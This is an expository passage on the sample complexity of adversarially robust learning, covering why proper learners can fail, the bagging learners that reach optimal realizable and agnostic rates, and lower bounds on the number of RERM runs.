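Axis-parallel boxes are another class for which D is easy to calculate. A box labels an input positive when each of its N coordinates lies between a lower and an upper limit, as in a rule about a patient's age and blood pressure. If the adversary can shift each coordinate by up to r, a positive example is robustly correct when each of the box's 2N sides lies at least r beyond it. A negative example is a robust error when each side either reaches it or falls short of it by at most r. Each example therefore places one condition on each side.

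Given any 2N + 1 examples, we can mark one with the strictest condition for each side. At least one example remains unmarked, and its conditions hold whenever those of all the marked examples do. One error pattern is therefore impossible, so D is at most 2N. Widely spaced points on the axes show that D equals 2N, which is also the ordinary VC dimension of boxes.

A more general method splits robust error into two parts. If U(x) contains x, then h makes a robust error on (x, y) exactly when it mislabels x or gives some z in U(x) a different label from x. The set of inputs with such a z is called the margin of h. The labels and margins determine the pattern of robust errors, so the number of error patterns is at most the number of label patterns times the number of margin patterns. If the class of margins also has finite VC dimension, D is finite. *Black-box Certification and Learning under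 Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that proper learning is possible under this condition. It conjectures that most natural classes and perturbation sets satisfy the condition, and gives linear classifiers with norm balls as an example. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) assumes that the robust loss class has finite VC dimension and cites the same linear case in support.

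Cullina and colleagues left calculating D for neural networks and piecewise linear classifiers as an open problem in 2018. *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2019) applies their definition to networks. For a fixed architecture with threshold or ReLU units (a ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), one can at least prove that D is finite when U(x) is a ball in a usual norm. Polynomial inequalities in z, x and the weights can express the statement "some z in U(x) gets the wrong label". A theorem of Tarski lets one eliminate z, leaving a finite set of polynomial inequalities in x and the weights, and any class defined this way has finite VC dimension. This proof does not show how much larger D is than d.

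| Class | Perturbations | d | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| thresholds | shift by up to r | 1 | 1 |
| axis-parallel boxes | shift each coordinate by up to r | 2N | 2N |
| halfspaces | norm ball | N + 1 | N + 1 |
| halfspaces | free movement in q dimensions | N + 1 | N + 1 − q |
| finite class | any | at most log₂\|H\| | at most log₂\|H\| |
| any VC class | at most k per input | d | at most of order d·log k |
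| fixed network architecture | norm ball | finite | finite, exact value open |
| class built by Montasser and colleagues | balls in a continuous space | 1 | infinite |

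## Why can every learner that must choose from the class fail?

Montasser and colleagues built a class of VC dimension 1 whose robust loss class has infinite VC dimension. Every proper learner fails on this class, including robust empirical risk minimization (RERM). Using a different surrogate loss or a better search for perturbations doesn't help as long as the learner has to output a member of the class.

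### A private set of errors for every pattern

Let x_1, …, x_m be inputs far enough apart that the balls U(x_i) of radius r around them do not overlap, and give each x_i the label +1. For every string b of m bits, let Z_b contain one input from U(x_i) for each i with b_i = 1. Each chosen input must differ from x_i and appear in no other string's set. The classifier h_b assigns −1 to the inputs in Z_b and +1 to all others.

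If b_i = 1, the ball U(x_i) contains a private input of h_b, so h_b makes a robust error on x_i. If b_i = 0, h_b labels the whole ball correctly. Together, the 2^m classifiers produce all 2^m patterns of robust error, so the robust loss class shatters the m examples and D is at least m.

The VC dimension is nevertheless at most 1. To shatter two inputs z and z′, the class would need one classifier that labels both as −1 and another that labels z as −1 and z′ as +1. Both would label z as −1, but at most one classifier in the class does so, because the private sets do not overlap.

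For m = 2, the two examples can be the points 0 and 10 on the real line, with r = 1.

| Classifier | Inputs labeled −1 | Robust error at 0 | Robust error at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_00 | none | no | no |
| h_10 | 0.1 | yes | no |
| h_01 | 10.1 | no | yes |
| h_11 | 0.2 and 10.2 | yes | yes |

All four classifiers label 0 and 10 themselves correctly, so they differ only in their robust errors. In general, each ball must contain 2^(m−1) private inputs, which is possible in a continuous space.

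### How a proper learner fails

The class above still contains the classifier that is positive everywhere, so a proper learner could succeed by outputting it. To make a proper learner fail when it receives n examples, Montasser and colleagues apply the construction to 3n points and keep only the classifiers whose bit strings contain exactly n ones. Each remaining classifier makes robust errors on n of the 3n points and none on the other 2n.

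Choose 2n of the 3n points at random, and let P be uniform over them, with all labels +1. The problem is realizable because the classifier whose n errors are on the omitted points has zero robust risk. The learner does not know which points P omits.

A proper learner has to output a classifier with n errors, so it should try to place them on points outside P. Suppose its n examples contain s distinct points. Of the 3n − s points it has not seen, 2n − s belong to P, and the learner cannot tell from the sample which ones. An unseen point therefore belongs to P with probability (2n − s)/(3n − s), which is at least 1/2 because s is at most n. On average, at least n/2 of the n errors fall on points of P. Each point of P has probability 1/(2n), so the average robust risk is at least 1/4.

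This average is taken over the random choice of P, so for at least one P the learner's average robust risk is at least 1/4. For that P, the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Otherwise, the average would be below 1/7 + (6/7)·(1/8) = 1/4.

In the smallest case, n = 1, there are three points and three classifiers, and each classifier has a robust error on a different point. P is uniform on two of the points, and the learner sees one of them. Two classifiers are robustly correct on that example, one with robust risk 0 and the other with robust risk 1/2, and the learner can only guess between them.

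### Failure at every sample size

With enough data, the learner can still succeed on this class. When n = 100, for example, P covers 200 points, and the sample contains all of them after about 1,200 draws on average. RERM then has zero robust risk. To get a single class for which no sample size is enough, Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many of these classes.

For every n, let X_n be a separate set of 3n points and H_n the class built on it, with no two balls overlapping. Every classifier in H_n also labels every point in the other sets −1. The joined class is the union of all the H_n.

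The class still has VC dimension at most 1, because no pair of inputs can be shattered. A pair that includes a private input cannot be, since only one classifier labels that input −1. Two points in the same X_n always get the same label, and two points in different sets never both get +1. Every other input gets +1 from all classifiers.

For any sample size n, the distribution P can now be supported on 2n points of X_n. Classifiers outside H_n mislabel all of these points even without an adversary, so choosing one cannot help the learner, and the previous argument applies to the classifiers in H_n. Therefore no sample size is enough for a proper learner to reach a robust risk of 1/8 with probability above 6/7 under every P. RERM eventually succeeds under each distribution in this proof, but the number of examples it needs is unbounded across distributions.

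### Three votes are enough

In this proof, one training example reveals which set X_n the distribution uses, and every input in the balls around X_n should be labeled +1. The learner can still fail because it must choose from H_n, and no member of H_n labels all of these inputs +1.

A majority vote of three different classifiers from H_n succeeds. The private sets do not overlap, so at most one classifier in H_n mislabels any given input in these balls. At least two of the three voters are right at every such input, so their majority is robustly correct on all 3n points. Each voter alone may have a robust risk of 1/2. All three may even fail on the same example, but they fail at different perturbations, and the adversary can choose only one. Montasser and colleagues also proved that a suitable vote succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension.

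### Why ordinary learning has no such gap

Without an adversary, a classifier can err on x only by mislabeling x itself. D therefore equals d, and a class that produces every error pattern on many examples is hard for improper learners too. In the robust problem, a classifier can err on an example by mislabeling any of its allowed perturbations, so a class can produce every error pattern on the examples and still vary very little at any single input.

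A weak version of the effect exists in ordinary learning. Take 100 inputs and 100 classifiers, each of which labels a different input −1 and the rest +1, and let P be uniform over 99 of the inputs, all labeled +1. To find the classifier with zero risk, a proper learner has to identify the missing input, and it takes about 510 draws on average to see the other 99. An improper learner can label every input +1. But this class has VC dimension 1, and a proper learner that guesses wrong mislabels only one of the 99 inputs, so its risk is 1/99. In the robust construction, a proper learner can be made to err on a third of all the points.

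*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of argument to show that proper learners sometimes can't avoid the logarithmic factor in ERM's bound. In non-robust classification with two labels, the gap in sample complexity between proper and improper learners is never larger than this factor, but it can be infinite when there are infinitely many labels. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved in 2014 that some classes with infinitely many labels can be learned only by improper learners, so proper learners can fail even without adversarial perturbations.

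### When a proper learner does succeed

A finite D is sufficient for proper learning, and so is having members of H that can closely imitate a majority vote. Bousquet and colleagues define the projection number k_p as the smallest whole number k ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of classifiers from H (repeats allowed), some member of H agrees with their majority vote at every input where fewer than a fraction 1/k of the classifiers dissent.

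The projection number k_p is 2 for thresholds, because a vote of thresholds is itself a threshold. For halfspaces on N coordinates, k_p = N + 2. The projection number is infinite for the class in which each classifier labels exactly one whole number +1. A vote of many different members of this class is −1 everywhere, with at most one member voting +1 on any number, but no member is −1 everywhere. Adding the constant −1 classifier to the class lowers k_p to 2.

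Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that a class with finite k_p has a proper robust learner in the realizable setting, whatever the perturbation sets. The sufficient number of examples is of the order

(k_p·d·log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε.

The learner runs RERM on every subset of the training set, then outputs a classifier in H that agrees with the vote of the results wherever less than a fraction 1/k_p of them disagree with the vote. Suppose the learner leaves out the example (x, y) and the classifier it outputs mislabels some z in U(x). Then at least a fraction 1/k_p of the RERM outputs must also mislabel z. Otherwise the vote at z would be y with less than a fraction 1/k_p disagreeing, so the classifier would also label z as y.

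Any classifier that RERM outputs after training on a subset containing (x, y) labels z correctly, so the errors all come from subsets that omit (x, y). H can label the inputs z in only a limited number of ways, and counting subsets shows that at most on the order of k_p·d·log k_p training examples can have such a z. To make the guarantee hold with high probability, the learner produces many imitating classifiers and keeps one with few robust errors on held-out examples, so its output stays in H. For ordinary proper learning, the bound also improves on the bound of Bousquet and colleagues, which grows with k_p² instead of k_p.

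A finite projection number can help even when uniform convergence fails. Let 2^m points lie on a circle, one for each bit string b of length m, and for each i let U(x_i) be the polygon whose corners are the points with b_i = 1. For each b, some half-plane labels the point for b negative and all the others positive. This half-plane makes a robust error on (x_i, +1) exactly when b_i = 1. Half-planes therefore produce every error pattern on m examples, and D is infinite if the perturbation sets include such polygons for every m.

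RERM can fail here if it breaks ties badly. Let P be uniform over 2n such examples, all labeled +1. After n draws, RERM may return a half-plane that is robustly correct on the sampled examples and wrong on all the others, even though a half-plane that contains the whole circle has zero robust risk. But half-planes have k_p = 4 and d = 3, so the learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri succeeds while choosing only half-planes.

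The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Without an adversary, ERM properly learns the class whose members each pick out a single whole number, although the projection number of this class is infinite. A convex class of real-valued functions contains the averages of its members, so a learner that averages them stays in the class.

### How artificial is the construction?

The perturbation sets are ordinary balls, but the class is contrived. Its members are positive on each ball except at isolated points, which a random perturbation would almost never hit. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, show that proper learning can fail even when such points don't count. They count an error on x only if the classifier mislabels more than a fraction ρ of the ball around x, and prove that for every ρ in [0, 1) some class of VC dimension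 at most 1 has no proper learner.

In this class, all classifiers mislabel a common region that fills exactly a fraction ρ of each ball. Each classifier also mislabels small regions of its own, which push the mislabeled fraction above ρ on its own pattern of examples. The probabilities 1/7 and 1/8 are the same as before. When ρ = 0, there is no common region, but each classifier's own regions still have positive volume.

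The failure depends on which classifiers are missing from the class. Suppose we add to the joined class, for each n, the classifier that is −1 on the points of every set except the nth and +1 elsewhere, along with one classifier that is −1 on the points of all the sets and +1 elsewhere. The VC dimension stays at 1, but the projection number falls from infinity to 2, so a proper learner for the enlarged class needs only on the order of log(1/δ)/ε examples for small δ. This learner is improper with respect to the original class.

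The construction also needs very large perturbation sets. When each U(x) contains at most k inputs, the bound for RERM grows only with log k, and Montasser and colleagues note that a proper learner sometimes can't avoid this factor. For n = 5, each ball has to contain 1,001 private inputs. On digital images with 3,072 pixel values and shifts of up to 8 levels, the perturbation sets are large enough for the construction up to n of about 4,500. So there is a class of VC dimension 1 on these images that no proper learner can reliably learn from 4,500 examples.

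No natural class with a known D behaves this way under norm balls. For a network of fixed architecture with threshold or ReLU units, D is finite, so failure at every sample size is impossible. A proper learner might still need far more data than an improper one, and Montasser and colleagues asked in 2019 whether this gap exists for specific network classes.

Proper learning would be convenient in practice if it worked. Raman and colleagues point out that it is closer to how practitioners train deep networks and that proper algorithms are often simpler to implement. Whether a learner is proper also depends on how the class is defined. A vote of three networks with threshold units is itself a threshold network, about three times as large, so a learner that is improper for one architecture can be proper for a larger one.

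## How many examples does robust learning need in the worst case?

Although proper learners can fail, Montasser and colleagues proved in the same 2019 paper that every class of finite VC dimension d has an improper robust learner, whatever the perturbation sets. In the realizable setting, their learner needs d·d*/ε examples up to logarithmic factors, where d* is the dual VC dimension and can be exponential in d. Montasser removed the factor d* in August 2026. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri also removed the remaining logarithmic factors from the agnostic bound.

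### The 2019 learner

The older learner uses boosting, which trains classifiers one after another, each time giving more weight to the inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and then combines their predictions by vote. In the realizable setting, it works as follows.

1. Run RERM on every subset of the training set that contains a certain number of examples, proportional to d. This takes on the order of n^d runs.
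2. Sort all perturbed versions of the training inputs into groups, so that each of these classifiers gives the same label to every input in a group. Keep one input from each group. There may be infinitely many perturbed inputs, but there are only about (n/d)^(d·d*) groups.
3. Put weights on the inputs kept. For any weights, some classifier from the first step mislabels less than a third of the total weight. Add it to the vote, raise the weights of the inputs it mislabels, and repeat. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the voters are right at every input kept, so the vote makes no robust error on the training set.
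4. Draw on the order of d* voters at random and discard the rest. The share of correct voters changes by less than 1/18 at every input, so the majority stays right.

The final vote depends on only s training examples, where s is of order d·d*, because each of the roughly d* voters is trained on about d examples. The remaining n − s examples therefore serve as a test set. There are at most n^s ways to choose the s examples, and a vote with robust risk above ε makes no robust errors on this test set with probability at most e^(−ε(n−s)). The product of these two bounds is small once n is somewhat larger than (s/ε)·log(s/ε). Learning theorists call this a compression argument.

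To prove that d* < 2^(d+1), suppose H contains 2^(d+1) classifiers such that, for every way of assigning them labels, some input makes each classifier output its assigned label. Name each classifier with a different bit string of length d + 1. For each position j, some input then makes every classifier output the jth bit of its name. The classifiers produce every labeling of these d + 1 inputs, so H shatters them, which contradicts its VC dimension being d.

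For d = 10, d* can therefore reach 2,047, and d·d* can reach 20,470. For halfspaces, d* is about as large as d, and for networks of threshold units it is polynomial in d, so the 2019 bound is polynomial in d for these classes. But the bound left open whether some classes need exponentially more data for robust learning than for ordinary learning.

### Two ways to bag

Both 2026 learners use bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains the same learner on many random resamples of the training set and takes a majority vote.

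For each voter, Montasser's learner picks a random t between n/4 and n − 1, draws a bootstrap sample from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on it. The bootstrap sample consists of t draws with replacement from those t examples, so some appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. The number of voters is of order d* + log(1/δ).

Hanneke and Shaeiri's binomial bagging keeps each training example independently with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the examples it keeps. The exact version runs RERM on each of the 2^n subsets of the training set and outputs the majority label.

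Both learners achieve a robust risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ in the realizable setting from a number of examples of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε.

In the agnostic setting, a version of binomial bagging comes within ε of the best robust risk in H from a number of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

Neither bound depends on the perturbation sets, and both equal the optimal rates for ordinary learning up to constant factors. They can't be improved by more than a constant factor in the worst case, because they cover U(x) = {x}, for which robust learning is ordinary learning.

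The lower bound of order d/ε comes from a distribution on d points that H shatters. One point has probability 1 − 4ε, the other d − 1 points share the remaining 4ε equally, and the labels are chosen at random. A learner that has seen fewer than half of these d − 1 rare points has to guess on the others, so its average risk is at least 4ε·(1/2)·(1/2) = ε. Each example is a rare point with probability 4ε, so seeing half of the rare points takes at least about d/(8ε) examples.

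These theorems compare worst cases. Robust learning may need far fewer examples than ordinary learning for a fixed class and perturbation set, and many more on a particular distribution, such as a mixture of two Gaussians.

Both papers appeared as preprints. Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex for several of the ideas and proofs, and Hanneke and Shaeiri say they developed their main technical ideas iteratively with two language models. The realizable rate has two independent and different proofs, which makes a hidden mistake there less likely. Only the second paper proves the agnostic rate without logarithmic factors.

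### Why a vote works when one RERM fails

The robust risk of a single RERM, averaged over training samples S, can stay above a positive constant however large n is, as the construction with private inputs showed. In this risk, the adversary sees the classifier f that RERM learned from S and then picks the worst z in U(x).

Montasser bounds a different quantity, in which the adversary has to choose z before anyone draws S. For an example (x, y), let

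a(x, y) = the largest value, over z in U(x), of the probability that a RERM trained on a random S mislabels z.

The risk of a single RERM differs from a(x, y) only in the order of two operations. The risk takes the worst z for each S and then averages over S, while a(x, y) averages over S first and then takes the worst z. The average of a(x, y) over P is at most of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

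To see why, let φ be any rule that assigns each x a perturbation φ(x) in U(x). The functions that map x to h(φ(x)), for h in H, have VC dimension at most d, because if they shatter a set of inputs x, then H shatters the corresponding inputs φ(x). A RERM that makes no robust errors on S labels φ(x) correctly for every x in S, so it acts as an ordinary ERM on the inputs φ(x), and ordinary learning theory bounds its error there. This holds for every φ that doesn't depend on S, including the one that picks the input in U(x) on which RERM fails most often over random draws of S.

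A large vote fails on x only if at least half of the voters mislabel the same z, so a(x, y) must be at least about 1/2. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most twice the average of a(x, y). Three voters were enough for the private-input class because no two of them fail at the same z.

The classical bound on ERM includes a factor of log(n/d). Montasser removes it by using a recent result, which he credits to Aden-Ali and colleagues (2024) and to Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), that the average of a(x, y)² is at most a constant times d/n. If this result turned out to be wrong, the classical bound would still give his theorem with an extra logarithm.

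The learner has only one sample, so it trains each voter on a bootstrap sample instead of fresh data. A bootstrap sample of size n − 1 from n examples omits any given example with probability at least 1/e. Therefore, among the voters not trained on a given example, the share that fail on it is at most e ≈ 2.7 times the share among all voters, which changes only the constant.

### The leave-one-out proof

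Hanneke and Shaeiri get the rate without a logarithm by counting subsets. Given any n examples on which some member of H makes no robust errors, they leave out each example in turn, run binomial bagging on the other n − 1, and test the vote on the one left out. They prove that at most 60d of these n tests fail, for every choice of perturbation sets.

Let q be the number of failed tests. For each failed test i, let z_i be a point in U(x_i) that the vote mislabels. Let h_A be the classifier that RERM returns on a subset A of the n examples.

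**Many subsets give classifiers that make many errors.** Half of all 2^n subsets omit example i, and exactly these subsets vote in test i. If the test fails, the vote mislabels z_i, so at least half of the voting classifiers do too. These come from at least a quarter of all subsets. Summing over the q failed tests, h_A mislabels at least q/4 of the corresponding inputs z_i on average over all subsets A. Therefore, for at least 1/16 of the subsets, h_A mislabels at least q/5 of these inputs. Otherwise, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)·(q/5) = q/4.

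**Each error pattern comes from at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets.** By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, H can label the q inputs z_i in at most (eq/d)^d ways if q is at least d. The 2^n/16 subsets from the previous step therefore produce at most (eq/d)^d error patterns, so some pattern comes from at least 2^n/(16·(eq/d)^d) subsets. If h_A mislabels z_i, then A does not contain example i, because RERM labels all of U(x_i) correctly whenever it trains on that example. All subsets that produce the same pattern therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, so there are at most 2^(n − q/5) of them.

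Comparing the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so q cannot be large. The inequality fails for every q ≥ 60d. For d = 10, it holds for q = 348 but not for q = 349.

This proof does not use the size of U(x). The bound for RERM with k perturbations per example applied the Sauer–Shelah lemma to all nk perturbed inputs, which produced a factor of log k. Here the lemma applies to only q inputs, one for each failed test, because the predictors trained on a quarter of all subsets must be wrong at the same z_i. The first count would fail for a single RERM trained on the other n − 1 examples, since its failure on example i implies nothing about predictors trained on other subsets.

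In a random sample, each example is equally likely to be the one left out. The average robust risk of binomial bagging on n − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/n. With the sharper figure for d = 10, about 3,500 examples are enough to bring this risk down to 0.1. The classical bound for ERM without an adversary, at the same d and ε and with δ = 0.05, gave about 2,150. The new bound has no logarithm but a larger constant, so it improves on the classical bound only at smaller ε.

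### From an average to a guarantee

An average risk of 60d/n is weaker than a PAC guarantee. Markov's inequality converts it to a robust risk of at most 60d/(δn) with probability 1 − δ, which is 20 times the average when δ = 0.05. The optimal rate only adds log(1/δ) to d instead of dividing by δ. Hanneke and Shaeiri achieve this rate with a technique that Aden-Ali and colleagues published in 2023 for ordinary learning.

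The learner runs binomial bagging on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1, and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. In the analysis, the classifier from the first t examples is tested on example t + 1.

- Example t + 1 is new to the classifier, so the probability of a failure equals the classifier's robust risk. Over many tests, the number of failures stays close to the sum of these risks.
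- Suppose one knows the first t + 1 examples but not their order. Each is then equally likely to be the last, so by the leave-one-out bound the test fails with probability at most 60d/(t + 1). Summed over t, this gives at most about 60d·ln 4 ≈ 83d failures on average.

Applying concentration inequalities to both facts shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average robust risk over all t is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. If the final vote mislabels some z in U(x), at least half of the classifiers mislabel the same z, so the vote's robust risk is at most twice the average.

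### The number of RERM runs

The exact vote over 2^n subsets is infeasible to compute, so a practical learner draws voters at random. In ordinary learning, according to *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, 18·ln(2n/δ) bootstrap samples suffice, which is about 230 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Montasser reports that later work reduced this to a majority vote of three independent ERM runs.

A random selection of voters can misrepresent the full vote at some inputs. In ordinary learning this does little harm if such inputs are rare, but in robust learning the adversary can look for them, so the selection has to be accurate at every z. Each input can be treated as a function that labels classifiers. By uniform convergence over these functions, on the order of d* + log(1/δ) random voters approximate the full vote to within a small constant everywhere. Montasser also shows that, except on a small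 fraction of examples, at least three quarters of the full vote is right at every z in U(x), so the approximation doesn't change the outcome there.

This takes far fewer RERM runs than the 2019 learner, which needed on the order of n^d. The runs are also independent, so they can run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on the previous one. But the number of runs is exponential in d when d* is.

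Montasser proved that a learner that can access H only through RERM must, in the worst case, run it at least d* times. This holds even if the learner knows the perturbation sets, inspects every classifier that RERM returns, and combines them in any way. For every d and every sample size n, there is a family of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 such that any learner that runs RERM fewer than d* times has robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, for at least one class in the family and one realizable distribution.

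The case d = 1, with d* = 3, illustrates the proof. Every input has a hidden base label, and at most one classifier in the class gives it a different label. One classifier in the class, the target, has zero robust risk. For an example (x, y), U(x) contains inputs with base label y that only classifiers in a random set A can label differently. A includes almost every classifier but never the target, and each classifier in A makes a robust error on x.

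Suppose the learner runs RERM twice and gets classifiers f₁ and f₂. The class is so large that neither is likely to be the target. The two classifiers label inputs u and v as follows.

| Input | Base label | Dissenter | f₁ | f₂ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | +1 | f₁ | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| v | −1 | f₂ | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The two returned classifiers give u and v the same labels, so they don't help the learner tell which is which. The adversary can almost always use u when y = +1 and v when y = −1. Whatever labels the learner assigns to the two inputs, it is wrong in two of the four equally likely combinations of the true label y and the hidden arrangement of u and v. Its robust risk is therefore close to 1/2.

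Adding any third member of the class to f₁ and f₂ breaks the tie, and the majority vote is then +1 on u and −1 on v. The vote of any three members is right at every perturbation, because at most one of them is wrong there. For general d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers may be wrong at an input. If the learner holds at most 2·(2^d − 1) classifiers, the proof splits them into two groups of at most 2^d − 1 and lets one group be wrong at u and the other at v. With one more classifier, for a total of d*, one group would have to exceed that limit.

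The learner might still discover the arrangement from its training data or from RERM's choice among equally good classifiers. To prevent this, the proof copies the inputs into very many separate blocks and arranges each one at random. A test example almost always falls in a block that contains no training examples, and the identities of a few returned classifiers carry too little information to reveal the arrangement of more than a small fraction of the blocks.

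The construction uses a very large class. For d = 1, it contains 3,000^(n+1) classifiers, or about 10^38 when n = 10. The class also grows with the sample size, so the theorem does not give a single class on which a learner with fewer than d* runs fails at every n. The theorem also covers only classes whose dual VC dimension is as large as possible. For halfspaces on N coordinates, on the order of N runs are enough, up to the log(1/δ) term.

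### The agnostic bounds

In the agnostic setting, every member of H may make robust errors, even on its training examples. A majority vote errs on an example if half of the voters mislabel the same perturbation z, so its robust risk may be up to twice the voters' average robust risk. This factor of two only affects the constant when the best robust risk in H is zero. But when the best robust risk is 0.1, the guarantee cannot fall below 0.2, however much data there is.

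Montasser avoids the problem with a reduction from the 2019 paper. The learner runs RERM once on the whole training set to find the largest set of examples that a member of H can label robustly. It then applies boosting to these examples, with the bagging learner supplying the classifier in each round. The final vote makes no more robust training errors than the best member of H, and a compression argument bounds the gap between training and test error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most of order

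√((d·log²n + log(1/δ))/n).

The factor log²n is about 85 when n = 10,000.

Hanneke and Shaeiri remove this factor by replacing the majority vote with a threshold u that the learner chooses from data. The score of an input z is the share of voters that label it positive, averaged over prefixes of the first two thirds of the sample. The learner labels z positive if this score is at least u, and it picks the u that gives the fewest robust errors on the last third.

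Choosing a good threshold avoids the factor of two. Suppose (x, +1) is an example and the lowest score in U(x) is 0.7. Thresholds above 0.7, which make up 30% of those between 0 and 1, make a robust error on this example. The average number of robust errors over all thresholds therefore equals the total distance between the scores and the correct labels at the worst perturbations. Some threshold does at least as well as this average, and choosing it takes little data because thresholds on a single number have VC dimension 1.

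The last step of the proof bounds the distance between scores and labels with another leave-one-out argument. For each i, let z_i be the perturbation of x_i at which the score computed without example i is furthest from y_i. The proof splits the sample at random into a kept half and an omitted half. RERM, run on the kept half, makes no more robust errors there than the best member of H does. For a class of VC dimension d, the numbers of errors at the fixed inputs z_i in the two halves differ by at most order √(dn) on average. The total leave-one-out loss is therefore at most the number of robust errors that the best member makes on the whole sample, plus a term of order √(dn). Dividing by n gives an excess risk of order √(d/n), which corresponds to the rate d/ε².

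A refinement of this proof ignores small losses on each example and yields a stronger bound. If R* is the best robust risk in H, the excess risk is at most of order

√(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

For d = 10, δ = 0.05, n = 10,000 and R* = 0.01, this expression is about 0.005, ignoring constants. The bound that does not use R* is about 0.036, also ignoring constants. When R* = 0, the expression reduces to the realizable rate. The learner does not need to know d or R*.

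The table compares the learners, omitting constant factors. The last column refers to the realizable setting.

| Learner | Examples, realizable | Examples, agnostic | RERM runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| one RERM | can be unbounded | can be unbounded | 1 |
| boosting (2019) | d·d*/ε, up to logarithms | d·d*/ε², up to logarithms | n^d |
| bootstrap bagging | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | d/ε², up to logarithms | d* + log(1/δ) |
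| binomial bagging, exact | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | about 2^n |
| binomial bagging, sampled | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | not stated | n·(d* + log(n/δ)) |

The learner that achieves the optimal agnostic rate can't be run in practice as stated, because it averages over all subsets of each prefix. Montasser's agnostic learner needs only on the order of d*·(log n + log(1/δ)) runs of RERM, but it needs more examples by a factor of log²n.

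## Which classes can be learned against one given perturbation set?

Bagging learns robustly from a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension d, whatever the perturbation sets are. For a particular choice of perturbation sets U, far fewer examples can be enough. Some classes with infinite VC dimension, which no learner can learn without an adversary, are even easy to learn with one, because a powerful adversary leaves only a few classifiers that the learner needs to compete with.

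### Easy classes with infinite VC dimension

Montasser and colleagues gave an extreme example in 2019. Let H contain every classifier on an infinite input space, and let the adversary replace any input with any other, so that U(x) is the whole space. A classifier that uses both labels then makes a robust error on every example, so the learner only has to choose between the all-positive and the all-negative classifier. In the realizable setting every example has the same label, so one training example is enough. In the agnostic setting the learner has to find out which label is more common, which takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples.

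*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives a less extreme example. Inputs have infinitely many features, H contains all halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, and the adversary can set every feature except the first p to any value. As with finitely many features, only halfspaces that ignore the features the adversary controls can be robustly correct. The learner can therefore discard those features and learn an ordinary halfspace on the first p, using a number of examples proportional to p.

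In both examples the robust loss class has finite VC dimension D, so RERM would succeed too. But finite D is not necessary either, since an improper learner can learn the class with private inputs, which has infinite D.

### Shattering whole perturbation sets

The 2019 paper proposed two measures that take U into account. The stricter one, here called the whole-set shattering dimension, is the largest m for which there are inputs x_1, …, x_m such that, for every choice of labels y_1, …, y_m, a single h in H gives every point of U(x_i) the label y_i for all i. For linear classifiers and Euclidean balls of radius r, it equals the fat-shattering dimension at scale r, a standard measure of how many points a class can shatter with a margin.

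A large whole-set shattering dimension means the learner needs many examples, because it can only guess the labels of the sets it has not seen. But learning can be impossible even when this dimension is 0. Let r = 1 on the real line. The perturbation set of the input 0 is the interval from −1 to 1, and that of the input 2 is the interval from 1 to 3. They share only the point 1. Classifiers in H may give this point either label, but they all label the rest of the first interval positive and the rest of the second negative. The same arrangement repeats infinitely often along the line, at 10 and 12, at 20 and 22, and so on. H contains one classifier for every combination of labels at the shared points, and all of them label everything outside the intervals positive.

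Every perturbation set contains points whose label is the same under all of H, so no set can be labelled entirely +1 by one classifier in H and entirely −1 by another, and the whole-set shattering dimension is 0. For a learner with n examples, take 2n copies and toss a coin for each to decide whether P includes its left input, labelled +1, or its right input, labelled −1. Let P be uniform over the chosen inputs. Some classifier in H gives every touching point the label of the chosen input in its copy, so the problem is realizable. The learner sees at most n of the copies. In each of the others it has to guess the label of the touching point, and the adversary uses that point whenever the guess is wrong. The average risk is therefore at least 1/4 for every n, as in ordinary learning with an infinite VC dimension.

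The weaker measure, the robust shattering dimension, is the largest number of inputs that H can robustly shatter. H robustly shatters the inputs z_1, …, z_s if each z_i lies in the perturbation sets of two inputs x_i⁺ and x_i⁻, and for every choice of labels y_1, …, y_s some h in H labels all of U(x_i⁺) positive when y_i = +1 and all of U(x_i⁻) negative when y_i = −1. For each i, h need not be right on the other set. In the example, H robustly shatters all the touching points, so the dimension is infinite.

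H also shatters robustly shattered inputs in the ordinary sense, so the robust shattering dimension s lies between the whole-set shattering dimension and d. Montasser and colleagues proved that every learner needs on the order of

(s + log(1/δ))/ε

examples in the realizable setting, and (s + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting. The argument for the log(1/δ) term uses two shattered points, so it requires s to be at least 2. A finite s is therefore necessary for robust learning. In 2019 they did not know whether it is also sufficient.

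### A graph of datasets

Three years later Montasser and colleagues found a necessary and sufficient condition. They extended the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1994 for ordinary learning.

In the older graph, each vertex is a labeling of n fixed inputs that H can produce, and an edge joins two labelings that differ at exactly one input. Suppose a learner knows all the labels but one, and H allows both values for the missing label. An edge then joins the two possible labelings, and its direction determines which one the learner predicts. Haussler and colleagues proved that the edges can be directed so that at most d leave any vertex. If each of the n labels is hidden in turn and predicted from the others, the resulting learner makes at most d errors.

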